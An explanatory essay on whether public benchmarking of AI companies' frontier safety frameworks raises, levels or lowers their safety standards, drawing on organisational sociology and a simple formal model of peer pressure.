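# Does comparing AI companies' safety practices in public make them safer?

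## What is compared, who compares it, and what might follow

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for, limit and make decisions about severe risks from its most capable AI models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. Their titles differ (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but they are the same kind of document.

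Since the frameworks are public, outsiders can compare them, and several groups now do, some with grades. This is peer benchmarking, which means publishing companies' practices in a form that lets readers compare them, with or without scores. Most people who do it hope it makes companies safer, and it may. But a company that learns it is ahead of its rivals also learns that it could relax, and any company may find it easier to rewrite a document than to change what its engineers do.

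### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. If a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of dangerous ability, the company must have certain stronger safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is a good example because the company has acted on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the wording that applied in May 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Reaching it triggers a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic modelled its scale of safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens.

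When Anthropic switched the package on, it described two parts. The first governs use of the model. Separate automated filters, called classifiers, monitor in real time what users type and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. The second protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could run it without the filters. This part consists of more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would have to move them slowly or risk setting off an alarm.

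When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution. So even a threshold that seems precise on paper can be hard to apply. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, along with a promise to keep protections at least as robust as these safeguards.

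Many frameworks include a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model until its safeguards are ready. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause or delay whenever its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures, but it has since dropped that promise. METR lists nine elements that recur across the frameworks: conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, capability thresholds, security for the weights, safeguards on deployment, testing that brings out a model's full abilities, a timetable for the tests, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Six of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, contain all nine.

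### From one framework to twelve

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023, shortly before the first document appeared. Anthropic (2023) announced its policy on 19 September, crediting ARC Evals with originating the approach and thanking it for its advice. OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, dated the trial version of its Preparedness Framework 18 December. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's first version on 17 May 2024.

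Four days later, on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the United Kingdom and South Korea secured commitments from sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies. Those without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company was to set out when severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, to refrain from developing or deploying a model at all.

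Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also named the signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had released a framework for AI that runs on devices. California and the European Union have begun to write frameworks into law.

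### Who does the comparing

Those who compare AI companies can look at what a company promises (its text), what it reveals about its models and practices (its disclosure), or what it does (its conduct). These may not match, and the main comparers do not all look at the same one.

METR mostly works from the text of the frameworks, sorting passages under common headings and noting which companies have which elements. It gives no scores. METR says it hopes its list of policies will enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique". More recently, it has also started to look inside companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

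SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, also reads companies' written frameworks, but it scores them. In its largest exercise, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They acknowledge that a commitment on paper may not match practice, and that their scores record whether a commitment is present more than how good it is.

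The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades whole companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts used 37 indicators to give nine companies letter grades in six domains. The evidence came from public material and a survey of the companies. It mixes all three objects, covering framework text, disclosure, test results, the treatment of whistleblowers and military contracts. So when a company's overall grade changes, readers cannot tell from the grade alone whether the company changed its wording or its behaviour.

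Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored AI companies' disclosure since 2023. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team asked companies to report on 100 indicators and gathered the information itself when they declined. Companies earn credit for telling the public about their models and practices, whether or not those are safe.

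All of this takes judgement. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F, but warns that the judgement calls involved could limit how many people can credibly make them, and that assessors may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. For example, Anthropic's weapons threshold and OpenAI's nearest equivalent both concern novices, but OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while the sentence that defines Anthropic's threshold includes no baseline. A scorer has to decide whether one is stricter than the other.

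### How a comparison could act on a company

Public comparison could most obviously influence companies through their reputations. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Investors could use a comparison to judge their exposure to AI-related risks, and business customers could use it to judge the risks they might take on from a supplier. The trade publication eWeek (2026) already describes the Future of Life Institute's index as more useful for assessing a vendor's governance than for ranking products. This is evidence that the grades are being offered to buyers, but it doesn't show whether buyers act on them.

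Comparison can also make it harder for companies to call a safety measure impractical once a rival has adopted it. Anthropic (2026) reports that its ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible, with a reasonable burden on its operations, and that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against bioweapons misuse. Unfortunately, comparison can also give companies a reason to do less. In the same post, Anthropic warned that one company alone might be unable to implement the safeguards needed for still more capable models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

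A company writing its first framework today can also copy from existing material. METR's *Published company policies* links to example drafts and includes an offer to talk to companies that are exploring a policy. The Future of Life Institute lists, company by company, changes that would raise future grades with "relatively modest effort". Anthropic offered its own report on ASL-3 to others attempting something similar. Templates make imitation easier, but wording will probably spread faster than practice, because anyone can adapt a paragraph about classifiers in an afternoon, while building the classifiers takes research, testing and extra computing power for as long as the model is in use.

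Anthropic calls the hoped-for result a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards as they already compete on products.

### Four outcomes and the traces they would leave

Comparison might plausibly lead to four outcomes. In an upward ratchet, practices improve across the group and companies keep the gains. In convergence on the middle, the spread between companies shrinks because laggards rise, leaders ease off, or both. In joint weakening, companies lower their standards because their rivals' standards are lower. In decoupling, a company's practices differ from its formal policy.

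These would look different in data. Three imaginary companies score 60, 40 and 20, so their average is 40 and their spread, from highest to lowest, is also 40. The table gives invented scores for the following year.

| Outcome | New scores | Average | Spread | Lowest | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward ratchet | 70, 55, 40 | 55 | 30 | 40 | Do the gains survive later revisions? |
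| Convergence on the middle | 45, 40, 35 | 40 | 10 | 35 | Did the leader fall, or only the laggard rise? |
| Joint weakening | 45, 30, 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 | Do companies cite rivals when they lower a standard? |
| Decoupling | 70, 55, 40 (text) | 55 | 30 | 40 | Does conduct stay at 60, 40, 20? |

Decoupling and an upward ratchet look the same in text scores, however carefully the frameworks are read, so telling them apart requires evidence about companies' conduct. Confirming a ratchet also takes at least three rounds of scores, because two can show a rise but not whether companies kept what they had gained.

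Convergence might also look like the early stage of a ratchet. If the leader had stayed at 60 while the others climbed to 50 and 45, the average would have risen and the spread would have shrunk. Convergence and a ratchet differ in what the leader does next.

Joint weakening is harder to establish than a falling average, because it requires showing that companies weakened their safeguards in response to rivals. A company might instead drop a safeguard after learning that it does not work. The reasons a company gives for a change are better evidence than the change itself. Anthropic anticipated the danger in 2023, when a footnote to its policy excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, expressly to avoid a "race to the bottom". Without that exclusion, one company's dangerous model would make the next one look harmless by comparison.

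The outcomes can also occur together. Companies' safety frameworks might become longer and better while their conduct stays the same, or companies might converge on stronger security but weaker commitments to pause.

Scores can also change because the criteria or the set of companies changed. In 2025 the Stanford-led team added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without changing anything it disclosed. The Future of Life Institute graded six companies in its first edition in 2024 and nine in the summer of 2026. Adding weak performers can lower both the average and the lowest score even if every company already in the table has improved. The most reliable comparison over time follows the same companies on the same criteria.

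### Why resemblance is weak evidence

The frameworks resemble each other, which might be a result of comparison. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Anthropic counts this as a success of its own policy. Anthropic has an interest in claiming that influence, but Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also hold that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

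On 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2023) said it was already developing its Preparedness Framework. It may have started work in response to the announcement or well before it, so the timing doesn't settle whether Anthropic influenced OpenAI.

Companies also drew on common sources. METR originated the idea, advised Anthropic and offers help to anyone else who asks. In 2023 the British government was promoting such policies under the name "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to that government, confirms this, and Dragan and colleagues used the same phrase for the approach that Google DeepMind was following. From May 2024 the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) called for thresholds, mitigations and a process for halting. Twenty companies following that text would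 have produced rather similar documents even if none had read a rival's framework.

A company's safety policy occasionally shows the influence of both its competitors and organisations that have been advising the whole field. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, as well as METR, the British government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

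Even proof that companies imitate each other would not show that public comparisons influence them, since a company can copy a rival's document without caring how an outsider ranks it. METR published its first comparison of frameworks in August 2024, and the Future of Life Institute published its first index that November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by then, so these comparisons can't explain why they adopted them and can at most explain what companies did afterwards.

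The strongest test would be to grade some companies, leave similar ones ungraded, and see which changed more. Nobody has done this, and the groups that publish comparisons now cover most of the leading developers, which leaves few companies for a control group. A weaker test could use the specific recommendations that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute publish. If companies adopted the recommended provisions sooner than equally demanding ones that nobody had recommended, that would suggest that the comparison was a cause. However, the groups might have recommended changes that companies were already going to make.

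## Sociological theory: why organisations come to resemble each other

Since the 1970s sociologists have studied why organisations in the same line of work end up with the same departments, policies and procedures, even where nobody has shown that these improve anything. They have mostly looked at schools, hospitals and city governments. These are useful comparisons for AI safety, where outsiders also have trouble telling whether an organisation does its job well.

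### Adopting a structure to look legitimate

The older explanation of formal structure (departments, job titles, written policies) was that it helps managers coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, objected that this assumes organisations work as their formal structure prescribes, when researchers kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and evaluations too vague to guide anyone. They proposed that formal structure also comes from beliefs, shared across modern societies, about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these beliefs myths, though they may well be true, because people take them for granted without checking their results.

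An organisation that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy, meaning that others accept it as proper and competent. Lenders, donors and officials then trust it more readily. An organisation that omits the structure looks negligent. Meyer and Rowan point out that a No Smoking sign helps protect an employer from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. They also note that econometric analyses help win over investors even if no one reads or believes them, and that managers can cite the analyses as proof that they acted prudently when a plan fails. A frontier safety framework could similarly reassure people about an AI company beforehand and excuse the company if something later goes wrong.

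A structure built on society's rules fits the work badly, because the rules are general, the work is full of particular cases, and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organisation could refuse the rules, admit that its structure doesn't fit, or promise to reform, but each of these would lose it some legitimacy or support. Meyer and Rowan argue that it will usually decouple the two instead, keeping the structure for outsiders to see while the work goes on separately. Managers hand the work to professionals and leave them alone. They keep goals vague and avoid collecting figures on results; a hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats but not those it cures. Inspection would expose the gap between structure and work, so the organisation keeps it to a minimum or turns it into a ritual. Accreditors, trustees and governments often go along with this, because taking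 credentials at face value is easier than checking.

Organisations in the same industry therefore tend to look alike on paper, while their actual practices vary a good deal. If this holds for AI companies, anyone comparing them by their safety frameworks would see the similarities but miss the differences in practice.

According to Meyer and Rowan, people inside a decoupled organisation mostly act in good faith, and their public show of commitment can lead them to work harder to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such organisations serve society better or worse than tightly managed ones.

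They also say the argument applies best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells, but they cannot inspect a school leaver the same way. A customer of an AI company can find out in an afternoon whether its model writes working code, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether a skilled thief could steal the model's weights. Outsiders can partly test some safeguards. For instance, they can try to talk a model past its filters and publish what happened, which makes a purely ceremonial filter hard to keep up. So decoupling should be worst in security and internal decision-making, and mildest in whatever the public can test. This is an inference from an essay that relies on illustrations and leaves the studies it proposes to others.

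### Three routes to resemblance

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organisation would adopt what society expects. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983, explain how organisations across a whole field become alike. They define a field as the organisations that make up one recognised area of activity, including suppliers, regulators and customers as well as competitors. Once a field has formed, they argue, its members become more similar the more they try to change, because they all adopt the same solutions. They call this process isomorphism and identify three forms of it.

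Coercive isomorphism comes from outside pressure, either from the law or from an organisation that others depend on. In mimetic isomorphism, an organisation that does not know what works copies one that seems successful. Japan's government did this in the late nineteenth century, when it sent officials to study the army and courts in France and the navy in Britain. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who took the same degrees, read the same journals and move between the same employers bring the same idea of good practice to each organisation.

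Organisations can copy a practice through any of the three mechanisms even if it doesn't work. DiMaggio and Powell describe a public television station that reorganised into divisions, like a large corporation. The change duplicated some services, and the station's executives doubted it was more efficient, but they believed it would impress the commercial firms they dealt with.

DiMaggio and Powell also said when resemblance should be strongest, and their conditions can be held against the AI industry one at a time.

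An organisation with ambiguous goals should imitate more, since it can't measure its own success and has to rely on someone else's standard. This fits AI companies' safety frameworks well, because they all aim to keep severe risks acceptably low, but the companies have no common measure of "acceptably". Their commercial goals are much clearer, which may be one reason they try so hard to differ in their products.

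Uncertain technology should have the same effect. DiMaggio and Powell use the term for situations where people do not know which means produce which ends, and it fits AI safety closely. Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's own weapons threshold, and there have been too few AI catastrophes to show which safeguards prevent them. The theory predicts that organisations will copy those they perceive as successful, but success at preventing a rare disaster is invisible. A newcomer may therefore copy the safety policy of whichever company has the best models or the most revenue, though neither is good evidence of the policy's quality.

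Organisations that depend on the same sources of money, supplies or permission should also grow alike. This only partly fits the AI companies. Most of them need advanced chips, and most buy them from NVIDIA. They also need large business customers and the goodwill of the same few governments. But shared dependence should only make a practice spread if those who hold the resource care about it, and a chip supplier can sell to a company without reading its framework. Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google for capital and computing power, but it published a framework before they did. This is the opposite of what DiMaggio and Powell expected, which was that a dependent organisation would grow more like the one it depends on.

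The last of the four conditions is a professionalised workforce, which AI companies have in most respects. They hire from the same graduate programmes, their staff change employers often, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The companies share METR as an adviser, and the large developers can exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum. But AI safety is not a profession in the way medicine is, because no body licenses its practitioners or can strike them off for signing a bad risk assessment.

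Two lesser-known predictions matter as much for peer benchmarking. DiMaggio and Powell expected a field to become uniform faster when its members can see few alternative models, and a company drafting a framework in early 2024 had only two or three to look at. They also expected more uniformity as a field becomes more organised, meaning that its members deal with each other more, have more information to process, and come to see themselves as engaged in a common enterprise. A public table of twelve companies helps organise the field by showing each company who its peers are and what they have in common, so comparison could make frameworks more alike even if no executive cared about the score. Judging how much each of the three routes contributed to the existing frameworks would take a close reading of the documents.

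### Early and late adopters

If the first organisations to adopt a practice do so because they need it, and later ones because everyone expects it, then early and late adopters should differ. Two studies tested this.

*Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) traces civil service reform in 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political appointments with hiring on merit, usually by examination. It spread quickly in the few states that required their cities to adopt it, including New York and Massachusetts, and over decades where cities could choose. Among the cities with a choice, characteristics such as size and share of foreign-born residents predicted which ones adopted the reform early, but gradually stopped predicting adoption in later years. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were solving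 their own problems, while later ones adopted the reform because a proper city was by then expected to have it.

The inference is weakened by the possibility that, once the cities with the greatest need have adopted, the remaining ones may be so alike that their features could not predict much anyway. Later work also suggests that local circumstances mattered for longer. In *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, Ruhil (2003) analysed when 252 cities adopted merit systems between 1900 and 1940, and found that state rules and city features together largely explained the timing. The city features included size and the share of foreign-born residents, whose influence had faded in the earlier study. Both results can be right, because an average over forty years may hide an influence that weakens over time, but together they make it less likely that cities switched cleanly from adopting out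 of need to following fashion.

The civil service study implies that a late AI safety framework is weaker evidence about the company that wrote it. Nobody expected such a document when Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, so the decision to publish was evidence of Anthropic's own concerns. A company that published in 2025 may have done so only because it had promised to under the Seoul commitments. Those commitments are a natural place to divide early frameworks from late ones, with three of the twelve published before them and nine after. However, the commitments were voluntary, which made them much weaker than a state law, and by December 2025 eight of the twenty signatories still hadn't published a framework.

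The civil service example offers some hope that AI companies' safety standards will rise without slipping back. Cities rarely abolished the merit system once they had it, whatever their reasons for adopting it.

The second study examined what organisations adopted as well as when. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, combined survey answers and archival records from more than 2,700 American hospitals. They studied total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance that hospitals had borrowed from industry. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and gained efficiency, while later adopters took the package that other hospitals had made standard and gained legitimacy.

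Hospitals also belong to networks, through alliances and through chains under one owner. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Customization or Conformity?*, Westphal and colleagues expected contact with other adopters in these networks to affect early and late adopters differently. An early adopter with many adopters among its partners would conform less, since it could learn from them how to adapt the methods, while a late adopter with equally many would conform more, since it would learn from them what was normal. They also predicted that conformity would go with higher legitimacy and lower efficiency. The results strongly supported the overall account.

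The prediction about efficiency helps test whether late adopters conformed because early hospitals had experimented and found the best version. If so, the standard form should have made the late adopters more efficient, but Westphal and colleagues found the gains among the hospitals that tailored their versions.

This implies that a company that wrote its framework late would produce a document close to the standard one, which would improve its reputation more than it reduced its risks. One could check whether companies tailored their frameworks to their own risks. A company that gives away its model weights faces different dangers from one that keeps them on its own servers, so if both promise the same safeguards in the same order, at least one of them has probably copied. But there are only twelve companies, compared with 2,700 hospitals, so any pattern among them could easily be chance.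 The late AI companies also differ from the early ones in ways unrelated to timing, since some of them train less capable models and have less to guard against.

Levin (2006) looked at different parts of total quality management separately. Hospitals that adopted the programme after a powerful national accreditation body had started seriously inspecting the use of quality teams and training put that part into practice more fully than comparable early adopters had. Levin contrasts this with another part, where inspection stayed largely ceremonial, and calls the whole pattern selective decoupling. Late adoption is therefore not necessarily superficial. The later hospitals did more of what an inspector with power over them actually examined, whereas most groups that compare AI companies have no such power and examine documents.

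### Two ways for a policy to fail

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a gap between policy and practice is only one kind of decoupling. As pressure for accountability and transparency has grown, organisations increasingly have to do what their policies say. A second gap, between means and ends, then becomes more important. The organisation carries out its policy faithfully, but the policy has little to do with its intended purpose.

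Suppose an AI company promises to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. In the first kind of failure, it releases a model without finishing the tests. In the second, it runs every test on schedule, records the results and has a committee sign them off, but the tests are written exam questions that do not predict whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. An auditor who compared the company's records with its policy would catch the first failure but miss the second.

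A company may therefore be no safer even if its conduct improves along with its text scores. Writing concrete, uniform rules and checking that companies follow them could close the first gap, but such rules suit a field in which people know what works. Where people don't know, strict enforcement can force a company to keep doing something useless and leave it less room to try something better. Vaguer rules let it adapt, but also let it do nothing. This problem is severe in AI safety, because the uncertainty that encourages companies to imitate each other also makes it hard to write a rule worth enforcing.

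A gap between a firm's stated policy and its practice, known as decoupling, is not always intended. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where outsiders knew much less than the firm did, managers decoupled deliberately if they thought it served their interests. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, the gap emerged without a plan, and its size depended on how far managers agreed about what was being asked of them. Both conditions apply to AI companies, which know far more about their models than anyone else does and hear from governments, customers and safety groups that want different things. Publishing more information should help reduce deliberate decoupling,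 but it would do little for a company whose own departments disagree about what its safety framework requires.

People can also deceive themselves about a programme they sincerely support. Zbaracki (1998) used in-depth interviews to compare what organisations claimed about their quality programmes with what they did, according to AcaWiki's summary of *The Rhetoric and Reality of Total Quality Management*. Zbaracki found that managers heard success stories from elsewhere, built their own programme on them, and then selectively recounted their own experience as another success story. Together, these stories made the method look better than any organisation's actual results. AI companies that cite each other's published safety reports could make their safety practices look better than they are in the same way, without anyone lying.

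### What being ranked does to the ranked

The organisations discussed so far have been responding to a general expectation, which a published ranking expresses as a number. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) use "reactivity" to mean that people change what they do because somebody is measuring it. They studied the best-documented case, *U.S. News & World Report* magazine's yearly ranking of American law schools. The Obermann Center (2013), a research centre at the University of Iowa, reports that they held about 170 interviews with people in legal education for their research on these rankings.

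One mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A large part of a school's score came from surveys in which academics, lawyers and judges rated schools by reputation. Few of them knew much about most of the schools, so many relied on what they remembered of earlier rankings. Applicants also used the ranking, so a school that slipped a few places, perhaps through statistical noise, attracted weaker applicants the next year, which lowered its average test score and made the drop real.

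The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different qualities on a single scale. A law school that trains local public defenders has different aims from one that trains corporate lawyers, but a ranking that includes both shows only that the first is lower than the second. Schools then find it harder to justify spending on anything the ranking formula leaves out.

Schools responded by moving money, changing people's jobs and gaming the figures. They gave more of their scholarships to applicants with high admission test scores and fewer to those with financial need, and spent heavily on brochures for the academics who filled in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent time tracing graduates to record who had a job, which left less time to help students find one. Some schools moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, which the formula did not count.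 Others briefly hired their own unemployed graduates so they could report them as employed. This last practice is a small example of Bromley and Powell's second gap, because the graduates did have jobs when the school counted them.

Sauder and Espeland's *The discipline of rankings* uses two ideas from the French philosopher Michel Foucault to explain why law schools didn't decouple, by praising the ranking in public and ignoring it at work. One is surveillance, in which people who know that others may be watching them start to watch themselves. The other is normalisation, the habit of placing everyone on a single scale and treating distance from the standard as a defect. Rankings tempted people as well as threatening them, since a dean who despised the method could still enjoy a rise. *Rating the Rankings*, in Contexts, describes reactions inside universities that ranged from champagne and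 bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal, although most educators disliked the methods.

This is a serious challenge to Meyer and Rowan, who would have expected the schools to shield their daily work. But law schools had little protection, because one magazine's ranking dominated, appeared every year, and was acted on by applicants. AI companies face several comparisons, and there is little evidence that customers act on any of them. In *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank, and argued that having several rankings weakens the influence of each. A business school can advertise the ranking where it does best, and so can an AI company.

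If a safety grade ever gained that kind of influence, the experience of law schools suggests that companies would work hard on whatever it counted. Whether that made anyone safer would depend on the criteria. If the grade gave a point for publishing a threshold, companies would publish thresholds, but they might do nothing more. A point for letting outside testers try to break a safeguard, and for reporting what they found, would be harder to earn without doing something useful.

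### When words start to bind

Decoupling does not always last. For *The Myth Incarnate*, Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had long accepted "accountability" as an ideal while letting teachers work much as they liked. Then a new principal began to enforce it by monitoring lessons and holding teachers to the formal requirements. Hallett calls this recoupling, the process by which a policy and a practice that had drifted apart become tightly joined. Teachers lost their autonomy and their sense of what counted as good work, and they experienced the change as "turmoil".

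So an insincere policy can still matter later, because someone can enforce it. At an AI company, that could be a new head of security, a board member or a regulator. As frameworks pass into law, a company may become legally bound by a sentence it copied in 2025 to look respectable. Hallett studied only one school, though, so the study shows that recoupling can happen but not how often it does. Recoupling there also required a person with the authority and the will to enforce the rule against resistance.

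An AI company also differs from a school in who controls the rules. The school's accountability rules came from outside, and its teachers could not repeal them. An AI company writes its own framework and can rewrite it unless a law prevents it. If the company starts to find a promise inconvenient, it can remove it, as Anthropic did with its early commitment to pause, rather than quietly ignore it, as Meyer and Rowan's organisations do. This is more honest than decoupling, but it means that a company can close the gap between its text and its conduct by changing either one.

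In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert (2010) objects more broadly that the pressures DiMaggio and Powell describe can make organisations either more alike or more different, depending on conditions. Powerful actors may impose one model everywhere or protect an arrangement that suits only them. Imitators change what they copy to fit their own circumstances, and after several rounds the copies can differ from each other as well as from the original. Competition can push firms towards the most efficient practice or make them look for a niche where they don't compete directly with a rival.

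By this reasoning, a company near the bottom of a safety ranking could sensibly copy the leaders, or it could present itself as the developer that trusts its users and doesn't lecture them. With the second approach, a low grade from a safety group might even help it with some customers. If the gaps between companies' grades persisted year after year, that would fit Beckert's account better than DiMaggio and Powell's, and would not by itself show that companies were ignoring the comparison.

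### Alike, but at what level?

On balance, the theory gives good reason to expect companies' frameworks to be similar, especially among those that wrote theirs late. It also suggests that their practices will vary more than their documents do. Most of the conditions for imitation hold in the AI industry, and the hospital evidence is large enough to take seriously.

The theory gives almost no reason to expect the shared level of safety to be high or low. In Meyer and Rowan's account, organisations lose legitimacy when they depart from what others consider normal, whether they are unusually strict or unusually lax. The normal safety framework might contain a firm promise to stop or might not, and either arrangement could last for years. If it does, a company without such a promise looks reckless. If it doesn't, a company that makes one has to explain to its investors why it is restricting itself.

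Imitation doesn't determine how strict the shared safety practices will be either, because companies copy the one they admire whether its standards rise or fall. A company that copied Anthropic's policy in late 2023 would have copied its pause commitment, which is absent from the current version. The pressure to conform could be equally strong in both cases. Predicting how strict the practices will be requires knowing what safeguards cost each company, what it gains from being ahead of its rivals and what it loses by falling behind them, and the sociologists mostly left these factors out.

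## A formal model: when comparison raises, levels or lowers standards

The sociologists left out what a company gains or loses by standing out, which a small model can add. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to real companies. In it, the same comparison can raise, level or lower standards, depending on which companies lose by differing from the others.

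### One company's choice

Let s be a company's level of safety, on any scale where more is better, and let v be the level it would choose if nobody compared it with anyone. A high v might reflect managers who take the risks seriously, cheap safeguards, or customers who care. Comparison adds a cost that grows with the company's distance from the peer average, m. The company then chooses the s that makes this expression as large as possible:

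v·s − s²/2 − (k/2)(s − m)²

The first term is the benefit of safety. The second is its cost, which rises faster the more safety the company already has. The third is the cost of being out of line, and k sets how heavily it weighs. The company stops adding safety when one more small step costs as much as it brings in, which happens where v − s = k(s − m). Solving for s gives:

s = (v + k·m)/(1 + k)

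When k is 0, the company chooses v. When k is 1, it moves halfway from v to the average, and when k is 3, it moves three quarters of the way.

Economists often use payoffs of this kind to study how people influence their peers (*Quantile Peer Effect Models*, 2025). Morrill (2026), in *Degrading the Grade*, reaches the same formula for university teachers. In one term at North Carolina State University, one instructor of introductory microeconomics gave A's to 17% of the class, and another gave them to more than 80%. In Morrill's model, if the head of department penalised instructors for their distance from the department's average, their grades would bunch together but the average would stay the same. The head doesn't know the right standard and can't find it with a rule based on the average.

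### Who pays for being out of line

In an example with k = 1, three companies would choose 2, 4 and 9 if left alone. Each company treats the average as given when it chooses, and the average of the three choices must then equal that value.

| What costs the company | Safety levels | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no comparison) | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Any distance from the average | 3.5, 4.5, 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
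| Only being below the average | 4, 5, 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Only being above the average | 2, 4, 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

If companies are penalized for differing from the group in either direction, they converge on the middle. This is the market the sociologists described, where unusual strictness looks as odd as unusual laxity. The laggards raise their standards by a combined 2 points, and the leader lowers its own by 2.

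Comparison pulls low standards up when job applicants, business customers or regulators punish a company for being below average and nobody minds if it is above. With the average at 6, the company that wanted 2 moves halfway up to 4, the one that wanted 4 moves to 5, and the leader stays at 9. A company can build this upward pull into its policy with a matching commitment, which is a promise to try to adopt a rival's safeguard when that safeguard is more effective and affordable.

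A company may be penalized only for having higher standards than its rivals, as when customers leave for a model that refuses less, or when safeguards delay a release while rivals continue with theirs. In this case the leader drops to 6.6 and the other companies stay where they are, which is the simplest form of joint weakening. A marginal-risk clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards based on what competitors have already released, makes this outcome more likely.

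Stronger pressure widens the differences between the three markets. As k grows without limit, all the companies end up at 5 if they are penalized for both trailing and leading, at 9 if only for trailing, and at 2 if only for leading. So anyone who wants to give safety grades more influence should first find out which of these markets the companies are in.

The result also depends on which companies care about the comparison. Suppose the model penalizes any distance, but only the leader cares about its reputation among the people who read comparisons. The result is again 2, 4 and 6.6. A safety group's table could plausibly have this effect, since the companies that follow it most closely may be the ones already doing best.

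The choice of benchmark can raise standards. If companies measure themselves against the best performer instead of the average, their levels become 5.5, 6.5 and 9, even though the model still penalizes distance from the benchmark in either direction. If they measure themselves against the worst performer, the levels become 2, 3 and 5.5. This gives people who publish comparisons a reason to show the best practice on each point alongside the average.

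The formula barely penalizes small departures from the average, and Morrill shows that this matters. If the penalty is steep from the first step away from the average, any common standard within a certain range can hold. With a penalty of 5 per unit of distance, the three companies could all settle at 4, at 7, or anywhere between, and none would gain by moving alone. This is a formal version of the sociologists' point that a strict norm and a lax one can both last.

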